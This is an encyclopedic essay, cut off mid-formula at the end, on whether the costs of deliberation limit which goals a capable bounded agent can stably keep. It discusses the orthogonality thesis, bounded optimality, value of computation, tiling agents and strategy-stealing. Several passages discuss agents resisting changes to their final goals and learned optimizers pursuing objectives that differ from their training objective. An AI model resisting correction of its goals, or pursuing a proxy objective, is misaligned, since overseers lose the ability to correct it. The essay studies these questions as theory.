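# How the costs of deliberation constrain which goals a capable agent can stably pursue

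## Goals, limited thought and the claim under test

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. The name comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Arguments about the thesis often start from agents with unlimited time and resources for thought. Real agents use up time, energy and memory when they think, and some goals take far more thought to pursue than others. Limited agents may therefore be better suited to some goals, such as those that split into separate parts or whose fulfilment is easy to check. Philosophy, economics and computer science all bear on whether this is so, and on whether it affects what agents want or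 only how they plan.

### Final goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and its other goals are means to its final goals. For example, someone who saves money only to travel would stop saving if travel became free, but would keep travelling.

Economists usually write an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. For someone who values only money and counts each euro as one unit of utility, the gamble's expected utility is 5, and it falls to zero if the chance of losing rises to two thirds.

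In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences meet three conditions. It can rank all gambles consistently, it counts no outcome as infinitely better than another, and its ranking of two gambles stays the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The agent need not have a utility function stored anywhere inside it. The conditions also put no limit on what the function rewards, so it could count paperclips or measure human happiness. They don't account for the work of calculating which choice maximises expected utility.

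### Three forms of the orthogonality claim

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The ends need not be sensible, so a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom adds that this is a claim about what is logically possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose.

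Bostrom also allows some exceptions. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very simple system might be unable to hold them. Connecting motivations to decisions also takes processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as "weak constraints", which is reasonable in a paper about superintelligence. But they bring the resources needed for thinking into the thesis, and it is far from obvious that they stay weak for an agent with fixed computing resources and a demanding goal.

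Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the AI Alignment Forum, splits the thesis in two. Weak orthogonality is the claim that for any kind of goal, there is a possible design for an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky excludes self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals that nobody could compute. The claim doesn't require every design to work with every goal.

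Strong orthogonality is the claim that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of achieving that goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of aliens offering people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If strong orthogonality is right, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally clever agent that does it for the money, without needing a blind spot that keeps it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

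Yudkowsky also makes the strong form falsifiable. He counts only the search for outward actions that achieve a goal as part of that goal's difficulty. If an agent had special trouble with the question "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing U?", where U is its utility function, but only for some goals, that would count against the thesis, because the trouble would not be part of those goals' difficulty.

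The claim under test lies between the two, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky states it; it is a new formulation, made for the purpose of this inquiry. Call it the weakened claim: any goal that can be tractably pursued can be some capable agent's goal, but on equal computing budgets goals differ in how well, how consistently and how durably agents pursue them. ("Tractably" means, roughly, without an explosion in computing time; the exact sense comes below.)

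Defenders of strong orthogonality can accept part of the weakened claim. If proving theorems is harder than bending wire, an agent that wants theorems will get less of what it wants than one that wants paperclips. The two positions conflict over how consistently and durably an agent can hold a goal. Suppose two goals are equally hard to achieve, and agents with the same budget hold on to one and drift away from the other. Then some goals are harder to keep for reasons other than how hard they are to achieve, and strong orthogonality is false. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more radical objection, arguing from the way organisms evolved that intelligence and values cannot be separated.

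### What a goal costs its owner

"The cost of a goal" can mean at least four things, and arguments in this area go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

An agent has to represent its goal. Representing "make paperclips" takes almost no memory or computation, but representing "respect everyone's reasonable expectations" may take a great deal, because that goal has many conditions and exceptions. Bostrom notes that if part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or process, and the agent is unlikely ever to be in a situation where that part makes a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. Suppose a clause is worth 1,000 points in a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance of arising. Its expected value is a thousandth of a point. If the resources needed to keep the clause would add more than that when used elsewhere, the agent serves its present goal better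 by deleting it.

The agent also has to evaluate how good a real or imagined outcome is. This is easy if the goal is to make paperclips, because the agent can count them. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky describes a goal that depends on a digital fingerprint of the quantum state of the whole universe. No agent inside the universe could work out how well it was doing at that goal.

The agent must also search for actions that serve the goal, which can be very hard even when evaluating them is easy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with jigsaws. A glance is enough to see that a finished puzzle is right, but finding the arrangement may require a painstaking search through the pieces. In a plain trial-and-error search, the agent evaluates every plan it considers, so the effort of one evaluation is multiplied by the number of plans.

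Finally, an agent that learns, rewrites its own program or builds a successor may have to check that it still pursues the goal. A musician who takes a bank job for five years to pay for a life in music faces a mild version of this problem, because they have to guess whether they will still care about music when they leave. Being good at music doesn't help them predict how their own mind will change. Yudkowsky refuses to count this checking as part of a goal's difficulty, so the strong form is most open to challenge here.

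### From bounded rationality to bounded optimality

The economist Herbert Simon made limited thought a subject of research in the 1950s. He wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could produce, given the information and computing power available to them. One of his examples was chess, where the textbook method for finding the best move examines every possible continuation. This would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level and takes the first option it finds that meets that level.

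The statistician Leonard Savage, working within expected utility theory, saw the same gap. To comply fully with the theory, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected, without being able to show it, that the attempt would end in paradox. His suspicion seems plausible because deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision.

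The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, get out of the regress by changing what the theory optimises. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action, which no real machine can do in an environment of any complexity, because by the time it has found the best action the moment has passed. A program that eventually finds what would have been the best action is possible but of little use: in chess it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. An agent that optimises its own deliberations needs time for that as well. So Russell and Subramanian optimise over programs. Take a machine M, the set L<sub>M</sub> of all programs that can run on it, and a range of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is

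$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. In words, it is the best program for a given machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a vast but finite number of programs, and under tournament rules at least one of them has the best expected chess results. Nobody knows which, but it exists and the machine can run it. Perfect play fails on the second count.

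Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of delay reduces a decision's value by a fixed amount, the best procedure in a set is the one whose decision quality, minus the loss from its running time, is highest. Suppose one procedure takes seven seconds and yields decisions worth 7 points, while another takes two seconds and yields decisions worth 5. If each second of delay subtracts a fifth of a point, the slower procedure scores higher, 5.6 to 4.6. With the same machine and goal but a loss of a full point per second, the faster one scores higher, 3 to 0.

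Two features of the definition matter for the weakened claim. First, Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of performance, which the program need not contain. The best program for a goal might therefore choose its actions using something else that is easier to compute. Second, utility has no natural zero or unit, so 50 points of paperclips can't be compared with 50 points of happiness, and we can't say that agents pursue one goal better than another until someone fixes a common scale. A reasonable choice is the share of the possible improvement that an agent captures, which is 0 if it does no better than an agent that acts without thinking and 1 if it does as well as an agent with unlimited thought.

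### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is deciding what to think about and when to stop. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, put it as a pair of questions: reasoning seeks to answer "what should I do?", and metareasoning "how should I decide what to do?". The standard tool is the value of computation, which goes back to work by Russell and Eric Wefald around 1990. It is the expected improvement in a decision from more thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula that, with the symbols slightly changed, reads

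$$\text{VOC}(t, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b']\right] - \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - c$$

Here b is what the agent believes now, t is a computation with cost c, and b′ is what the agent might believe afterwards. The first term is the expected utility of the best action after the computation, averaged over everything it might reveal. The second is the expected utility of the best action now. As long as some available computation has positive value, the agent should perform the most valuable one; otherwise it should act.

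Suppose option A yields 10 for certain, and option B yields either 0 or 18 with equal chance. Thinking reveals which, but subtracts c from the agent's total. An agent that wants as much as possible takes A if it doesn't think, because B yields only 9 on average. If it thinks, it takes B when B yields 18 and A when B yields 0, so it gets ½ × 18 + ½ × 10 = 14 on average before subtracting c. That is a gain of 4, so the value of the computation is 4 − c, and thinking is worthwhile if c is below 4.

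The same choice can call for a different amount of thought if the agent has a different goal. Suppose the agent wants at least 10 and does not care about anything above that. Option A satisfies this goal completely, so nothing the agent could learn about B would improve on A. Thinking therefore has a net value of −c, and the agent should not do it, however small c is.

How ambitious a goal is doesn't settle whether thinking is worthwhile. Suppose a third agent wants at least 15 and counts anything less as failure. Only B can satisfy it, so it takes B and succeeds half the time. If it thinks first, it learns in advance whether B will fail, but A would fail too, so it still succeeds half the time and thinking is again worth −c. Thinking is valuable because it may lead to a different and better choice, and the shape of the goal helps determine whether it can.

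Costs also explain why an agent with a limited goal would ever stop. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to test repeatedly whether there are 32 and whether they meet the specification. If testing costs nothing, the agent never has a reason to stop, but a small cost is enough to give it one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an undetected fault, each test has a 90 per cent chance of catching it, and success is worth 1 point. The first test is worth about 0.009 points, the second about 0.0009 and the third about 0.00009. If each test costs 0.0005 points, the agent tests twice and stops.

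Applying the formula exactly is usually infeasible, because the value of one thought depends on the thoughts that might follow it. A common approximation is to treat each computation as though it were the last. This works when returns diminish steadily, but otherwise it stops too early. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations of an approaching tornado to decide which cities to evacuate. One simulation may not be enough to change any decision, even if two would be, so a manager who looks only one step ahead runs none. In a simpler test, an agent had to guess which of two outcomes was likelier and could first gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, with a penalty for each. A stopping rule that Callaway and colleagues' method learned from experience came within about 5 per cent of the best possible performance and beat the one-step rule by 20 per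 cent on average. These are toy problems, but they fit the broader point in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) that some metareasoning can be better than none, even though perfect metareasoning is intractable.

De Sabbata and colleagues built the same trade-off into the training of two small language models. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for its length. The models wrote 23 to 32 per cent less than with a standard method that rewards only correct answers, and their average accuracy was slightly higher. The right answers never changed, so the penalty altered how much the models reasoned but not their target. Researchers have used the same theory to explain how people ration their thinking, though evidence about how people plan is not necessarily evidence about what they ultimately want. The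 question is practical for current AI agents because, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, they keep deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use on their next decision.

### Tractable and intractable goals

Suppose a committee can accept or reject each of n proposals. If the value of each proposal does not depend on the others, the committee can judge them one at a time, making n judgments in all. A goal of this kind is separable, meaning that its value is a sum of parts that can be judged independently. If the proposals interact, so that a bridge is worth building only with a road and the road only without a railway, the committee may have to compare all 2<sup>n</sup> possible packages. Thirty proposals make about a billion packages, which a computer could check in about one second at a rate of a billion per second. With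 a hundred proposals, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems as feasible or infeasible by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a problem counts as feasible if a conventional computer can solve it in a number of steps proportional to a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The weakened claim uses "tractable" in this sense. A problem with a large number of possible combinations can still be tractable, because an algorithm may not have to check them all. Sorting a list is tractable, for example, even though the number of possible orders is astronomical.

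Nobody has found a fast method for solving some problems. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Two examples are deciding whether some route through a subway network visits every station exactly once, and deciding whether three colours are enough for a map on which neighbouring countries must differ. A fast method for either would give a fast method for the other and for thousands of further problems. Some basic problems of probabilistic inference are also NP-hard, which creates a difficulty for any agent that has to predict the effects of its actions.

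Most experts believe that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, but no one has proved it. This question, whether P equals NP, was still open in late November 2026. That month Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far. The proof does not settle whether P equals NP, so arguments that rely on NP-hardness still depend on an unproven but very widely shared assumption.

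NP-hardness is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds, since it concerns the worst case. Tetris is NP-hard even to approximate, but the proof uses sequences of blocks built to be difficult. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes, the proof doesn't show how well a player can do with the random sequences of an ordinary game. Some problems also become easy when they are small. No feasible program could check every possible set of sentences for logical consistency, but a set that fits into human working memory is easy to check. An agent whose goal is NP-hard to achieve perfectly may therefore achieve it quite well nearly all the time. To show that a goal puts a limited agent at a disadvantage, one needs to know which cases the agent meets and how much it loses by settling for a good answer.

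### Two ways for a goal to last

A stable goal is one that persists while the agent learns, reflects and changes itself. This can happen in two quite different ways. The agent may never reconsider what to want, or it may reconsider and keep the same goal.

The best-known argument for goal stability concerns goals that survive reconsideration. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because the result would be terrible by his present values. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. In both versions, the agent must use computation to examine the proposed change, predict what its altered self would do and evaluate the result. Gandhi's case is easy because he knows what the pill does. An agent offered an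 upgrade with unknown side effects might not have enough time or computing power to work out that it should refuse.

The other kind of stability doesn't require such a calculation. Reconsidering a goal takes computation, and if the expected benefit doesn't justify that computation, the agent does better not to reconsider. Many people keep working towards a goal for twenty years without ever asking themselves whether they really want it.

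A goal that has lasted only because the agent never examined it and one that has survived reconsideration can both produce a long record of consistent behaviour. The difference can show when thinking becomes easier or something forces the agent to reconsider. The unexamined goal is then open to revision, while the other never depended on deliberation being difficult. To find out which kind an agent has, someone would have to give it both a reason to reconsider and enough time and computation to do so.

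## The case that a goal adds no cost beyond its own difficulty

Defenders of strong orthogonality expect a well-designed agent to keep almost any goal, even when it has a reason and the time to reconsider. They start from the familiar observation that people can be very good at producing things they don't care about.

### The payment argument

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay people for paperclips. Anyone who accepts the offer has to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot. Both are questions of fact, and neither is unusually hard. People working on them would still remember to eat. Even if they did not love science, they would fund research if they expected it to lead to more paperclips later.

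Both questions would have the same answers without the aliens, because the number of paperclips that a plan produces doesn't depend on why someone wants to know it. An agent that asks these questions for no further reason, and acts on the answers, can do all the reasoning that the paid humans did without believing that paperclips are good. Yudkowsky connects this with David Hume's observation that statements about what is never seem to yield, by themselves, a statement about what ought to be. A paperclip maximiser needs only statements about what is. When it considers rewriting its own program, it asks how many paperclips the new code would lead to, not whether the new code is justified.

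Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, argues that an agent that wants resources for making paperclips can get them almost as well as an agent that wants them for their own sake. This answers the objection that competition would weed out the paperclip makers because they would be worse at getting resources. The article traces a plan from the final goal down to a small task. To make paperclips, the agent needs control over matter, so it explores space. That requires probes, which require titanium, so the agent lays the next twenty sets of rails for the titanium cart. Each step must not wreck the steps above it, but an agent that only hoards resources faces the same constraint. Most of the thinking goes into probes and factories, and while laying rails the agent can mostly ignore what the titanium is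 for.

Arbital allows that some goals might carry an overhead. An agent that wants flourishing lives might have to make sure that none of its own computations are sentient, which could take, say, 5 per cent more computation. The agent should accept this overhead, because a helper that uses less computation but hoards resources and never gives them back is worse than useless to it. It could still fall behind its rivals. Suppose a hoarder doubles its resources every cycle while this agent grows by 95 per cent. After thirty cycles the hoarder has grown about a billionfold and has roughly twice as much as the other. The gap is small compared with the growth, though it could decide a fight over the same territory. The overhead is consistent with strong orthogonality, and the weakened claim predicts it, because it is part of the goal's own difficulty.

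However, the aliens in the story also count the results they pay for. This hardly matters with paperclips, because the agent can count them too. But suppose the aliens pay for every person whose life goes better in a way that the person would endorse after long reflection. A paid agent learns from each payment whether its last attempt worked, while an agent that wants the same thing for its own sake has to judge that for itself. Yudkowsky could reply that both agents need the same judgment, because both must predict the result before they act. This is right for a single plan, but over many attempts the paid agent receives corrections that the other agent has to produce itself. The payment argument is therefore most convincing for goals whose results the agent can check.

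### The goals that defenders leave out

Some goals fail the payment test. One is Yudkowsky's goal of making the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a string of 512 binary digits. Changing one character scrambles the whole string, and nobody knows a better way to get a chosen string than to try file after file, with a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>154</sup> each time. No payment would help, so the thesis doesn't imply that an agent could be any good at this goal, or at a self-contradictory one.

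Goals that specify the agent's reasoning are a different kind of exception. Yudkowsky's example is making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. The payment argument works because an agent can use the same search for plans whatever its motive, so the argument doesn't apply to a goal that dictates the motive.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but first grants that it is false if taken literally. Bostrom had given the example of a mind that wants to be stupid, and Armstrong adds an agent that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong also sets aside goals too complex for the agent to handle, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks what it wants.

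These examples are extreme, but less extreme goals also differ in how long it takes to judge outcomes against them. If an agent needs one second to judge how well an imagined outcome meets its goal, judging the outcomes of a million plans takes about eleven and a half days. With a goal that takes a millisecond to judge, it takes about seventeen minutes. Armstrong's restriction to goals of "feasible complexity" excludes the hopeless cases but doesn't remove this difference. The difference is also consistent with strong orthogonality, because judging outcomes is part of the search for a good plan.

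Bostrom proposed three "weak constraints", on memory, on processing power and on minds that want to be stupid. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, argued that at least two of them look strong. For any given agent, innumerable goals are too complex to hold, and innumerable others would undermine the agent if it pursued them. Both points are true, but innumerable goals also remain, so counting them doesn't settle much. The limit on memory mostly affects simple agents, while the dispute is about capable ones. Cannon's point about self-undermining goals is better, because it applies at every level of intelligence and covers goals that harm the agent indirectly, through its surroundings.

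Bostrom also concedes that an agent may change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, because others care what its goals are, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent. It may also give up intelligence that it no longer needs, as a sea squirt larva does when it fixes itself permanently to a rock and digests part of its brain. If thinking uses a lot of resources, an easy goal may give an agent a reason to become less capable. This complicates the idea that limited thought favours easy goals, because an agent may keep such a goal without staying intelligent.

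### What a denier would have to believe

Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof. He imagines a being with unlimited computing power that wants some goal G and sets out to design the best agent for achieving G that could run in our universe. The result would be a capable, physically possible agent with goal G, so someone who denies the thesis must say that this being would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years and a strong motive would fail to design such an agent, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one. Most strangely, because a society is also a kind of agent, they must say that a rich and highly motivated one could not achieve G. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

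The best agent for achieving G may not want G. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality allows for this, since the program that does best by some standard may not contain that standard. Armstrong avoids this problem by defining an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in all circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This is a reasonable way to talk about machines, but it makes the thesis a claim about results, and an agent could satisfy it while aiming internally at something easier.

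Armstrong also describes ways to build an agent that pursues a given goal G. One combines a worker and a gunman threatening him in a single program. The worker wants only to survive, and a simple monitor, acting as the gunman, punishes him whenever progress towards G slows. Since people will do almost anything at gunpoint without becoming less intelligent, the combined system should be able to pursue almost any goal. Another design joins a human-level AI that wants G to an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible only with certain goals must therefore hold that nobody could build an Oracle.

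Both recipes need a component that can tell whether things are going well by the standard of G. In the summary, Armstrong claims that an AI could have any "easily measurable" goal, which is a substantial restriction. A monitor that takes a week to notice failure would enforce G poorly. Armstrong also doesn't claim to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time, only that the combinations can exist. Armstrong argues strongly against the idea that the superintelligences people might actually build would all converge on a few goals, but finds it more plausible that some kinds of goals would be out of reach.

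### Agents that keep their goals

Existence arguments provide little evidence about whether an agent will keep its goal after rewriting itself. Yudkowsky's thesis covers this question, because it doesn't count trouble in keeping a goal as part of the goal's difficulty. If it did, such trouble could never be evidence against the thesis. But it is evidence only if it depends on which goal the agent has.

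Some theory suggests that a goal's content doesn't matter here. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded that the option of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Their condition places no restriction on what the function rewards.

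To meet such a condition, an agent has to be able to trust its successor. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that an action serves their goal. These agents run into a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. For a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic, and a statement P, it reads

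$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

where T is the system, ⊢ means "proves" and □P means "T proves P". In words, the system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't certify all its own proofs in advance. So an agent can't prove that a successor with the same system will be right whenever it proves that an action is safe. It can vouch for a successor with a weaker system, which can vouch for a weaker one still, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting line of agents with ever weaker logical theories. The trouble reaches beyond agents of this type. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves, and offers two replacements that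 avoid this.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to keeping a goal, but it applies to statements about any subject, so it obstructs the goal of happiness as much as the goal of making paperclips. There are also ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

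By early 2017, researchers in this line of work had specified agents that reason about themselves, keep their preferences, cope with uncertainty about logic and can be given any utility function. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If that means 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> steps, a machine that performs a billion steps a second needs about four seconds for size 5 and about 585 years for size 6. Such agents are too slow to use, but one can be specified for every goal. Yudkowsky therefore challenges critics who think that all AIs will end up valuing sapient life to explain why people could find an efficient version of the design for that goal but never for making paperclips.

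The known failures of tiling give defenders some further support, because they come from how an agent decides, not from what it wants. In Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an agent that only wants paperclips will build only successors that want paperclips, but an agent that satisfices may approve of building a maximiser, since a maximiser's results would also be good enough. The successor can then have the same utility function without the restraint. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to save computation by satisficing, but it doesn't show that some goals are harder to keep than others.

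### Later work, and what silence proves

Researchers have made some progress since 2017. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents avoid Löb's obstacle because they don't need proofs. They follow updateless decision theory, which means they do whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. The simplest theorem is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

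Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no real agent can settle everything in one enormous calculation. A second theorem covers an agent that decides case by case without knowing exactly what it will do later. It relies on the strong assumptions that each act of self-modification can change only one entry in the agent's policy, and that the agent knows how good its future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it. They have only conjectures about an agent with realistic limits on computation, and expect even the theorem they hope to prove to be "woefully unrealistic".

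The field is also tiny. Yudkowsky's article warns critics that work on tiling hasn't halted. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help from late 2024, Demski knew of no one else who had worked on the problem before and was still doing so. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a follow-up paper as an incremental improvement. The follow-up gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, whereas the earlier paper had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked. The next month, in *Coherent Care*, Demski was still looking for an achievable next theorem. The failure to find a goal that resists tiling is much weaker evidence than it would be if hundreds of people had spent a decade looking for one, because only a handful of people have worked on tiling and they were mostly looking for something else.

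These theorems also wouldn't reveal such a goal if it existed. Every specification leaves the utility function open, which Yudkowsky finds encouraging, but the researchers built the models that way. Demski and colleagues' theorems give the agent the expected utility of each action without any computation, however hard the goal would be to evaluate, so they can't show that one goal takes more deliberation to keep than another. The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also excludes some goals. For example, an agent that cares whether its own computations suffer might have an excellent reason to rewrite itself even if its outward behaviour stayed the same.

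One difficulty does seem to vary with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent that can't write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor helps, and it treats the tiling problem as harder when the successor is more intelligent than its maker. A paperclip maximiser can copy a short definition of its goal into the new program, but an agent whose goal exists only in its learned reactions has no such definition to copy. Defenders can answer that some other agent might hold the same goal in explicit form, which is enough for the weak thesis. For the strong thesis, they would need to show that writing the goal out, storing it and checking that a more intelligent successor reads it correctly adds no cost beyond the goal's own difficulty, which nobody has shown.

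Yudkowsky's challenge is hard to answer for anyone who thinks every AI will converge on kindness. It is weaker against the narrower claim that efficient designs will need more resources for some goals than for others, and against Paul Christiano's position. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that powerful bounded systems can stably hold only some of the tractable goals.

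## The case that limited thought favours goals that are cheap to check

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano has suggested that an agent that modifies itself might be able to keep only goals that are direct functions of sense data, meaning goals whose fulfilment it can work out from what its cameras and other inputs record. For any other kind of goal, an agent that retrains its own parts may be unable to supervise the retraining properly. Yudkowsky adds the caution "if we're quoting him correctly" and says Christiano doesn't consider this the most likely possibility.

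Yudkowsky gives this reason in half a sentence, but an example can fill it in. Suppose an agent retrains its planning software every night and wants a thermometer to read 20 degrees. It can score each plan by the recorded temperatures, so a fault in the new software shows up in the scores. If it instead wants the people in the house to be comfortable, it can't score plans from recordings alone. It also needs a model of people, which is learned too and may be wrong. If that model starts to count silence as comfort, retraining will teach the planner to favour plans that keep people silent, and the scores won't reveal the fault.

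Small differences in how reliably an agent can check its goal add up over many rounds of retraining. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, and the agent's checks catch nine faults in ten, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds. If the checks catch only half, the chance is below 1 per cent. A gap like this between two equally difficult goals would count against strong orthogonality.

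The numbers are invented, though, and nobody has shown that real designs work like this. Even an agent that can copy out a written definition of its goal would need a learned model to apply words like "comfortable", so the doubt is most serious for goals that an agent can recognise only by learned judgment. Yudkowsky mentions a theoretical agent, AIXI-tl, that can care only about functions of its sense data, but other designs need not share this limit. He also points out that Christiano's possibility would be bad for people, because the goals that don't last could include the human-friendly ones.

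### Goals that are easier to build around

Christiano has also written about whether an agent's goal affects how much power it can gain. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) considers an AI whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gives them a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can use for whatever they turn out to want.

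The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a game like Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Applied to goals, the idea is that an agent that wants people to flourish can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maximiser would, and need only differ in how it finally uses them.

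Christiano explained in the comments that he meant this as a premise for other arguments to use rather than an established fact, and he agreed that making it true was a research goal that deserved a better name. The premise has exceptions, and the important ones here arise because some goals are easier to check than others. A developer who trains an AI by rewarding good results can reward profit more reliably than wisdom. Institutions have the same problem, since a firm can pay sales staff by the sale more easily than it can pay managers for good judgment. Groups can also coordinate more easily around simple goals, because members can see whether the others are keeping to them.

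One of Christiano's examples combines a goal that is easy to check with one that is hard to check. A user tells an AI to make money and to keep the user in control of the company and its profits. The user can look at the accounts but, as Christiano says, may be unable to tell whether they are in control. He proposes training the AI on the judgments of an even smarter AI that knows as much as any rival about which resources are useful. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, doubted that people could copy a rival's strategy if it was too subtle for them to understand.

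These exceptions show that some goals are harder to give to an agent, which is compatible with strong orthogonality. An AI that did acquire such a goal might pursue it just as well. But a large agent also trains successors and hands work to other programs, and it has to know whether they are doing what it wants. This is the same problem its developer faced. An agent whose goal is easy to check can therefore delegate more with the same resources.

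Competition may favour some goals even among agents that can check their results well. An agent that wants only to grow can use up everything it captures to reach the next territory slightly sooner. An agent that wants the territory for something else can't copy this strategy without destroying what it came for, and it can't bargain for a slower race because its rival likes racing. This is a real exception to strategy-stealing, but it has little to do with limited thought, since the growing agent wins because it has no other use for its resources. Limited thought is more relevant to an agent that doesn't care what its successors want, which gains an advantage by not having to check them. Its goal may not last, however, so skipping the checks helps its descendants spread without making its goal more durable.

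An agent also does not gain by considering only what is easy to check. A hospital that managed everything by waiting times would rush its diagnoses and stop training its nurses, and soon its waiting times would grow too. Any advantage would belong to agents whose final goal is easy to check but who still put effort into difficult judgments along the way.

### Why learning may produce a cheaper goal

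All this leaves open how an agent would come to have a cheap goal when its makers wanted something else. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give an answer that depends directly on the cost of computation. They consider a training process that produces a system which itself searches through possible plans, and they call such a system a mesa-optimizer. The training process scores behaviour by one standard and the system ranks its plans by another, which may differ. With the notation slightly simplified, the relationship is

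$$\theta^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

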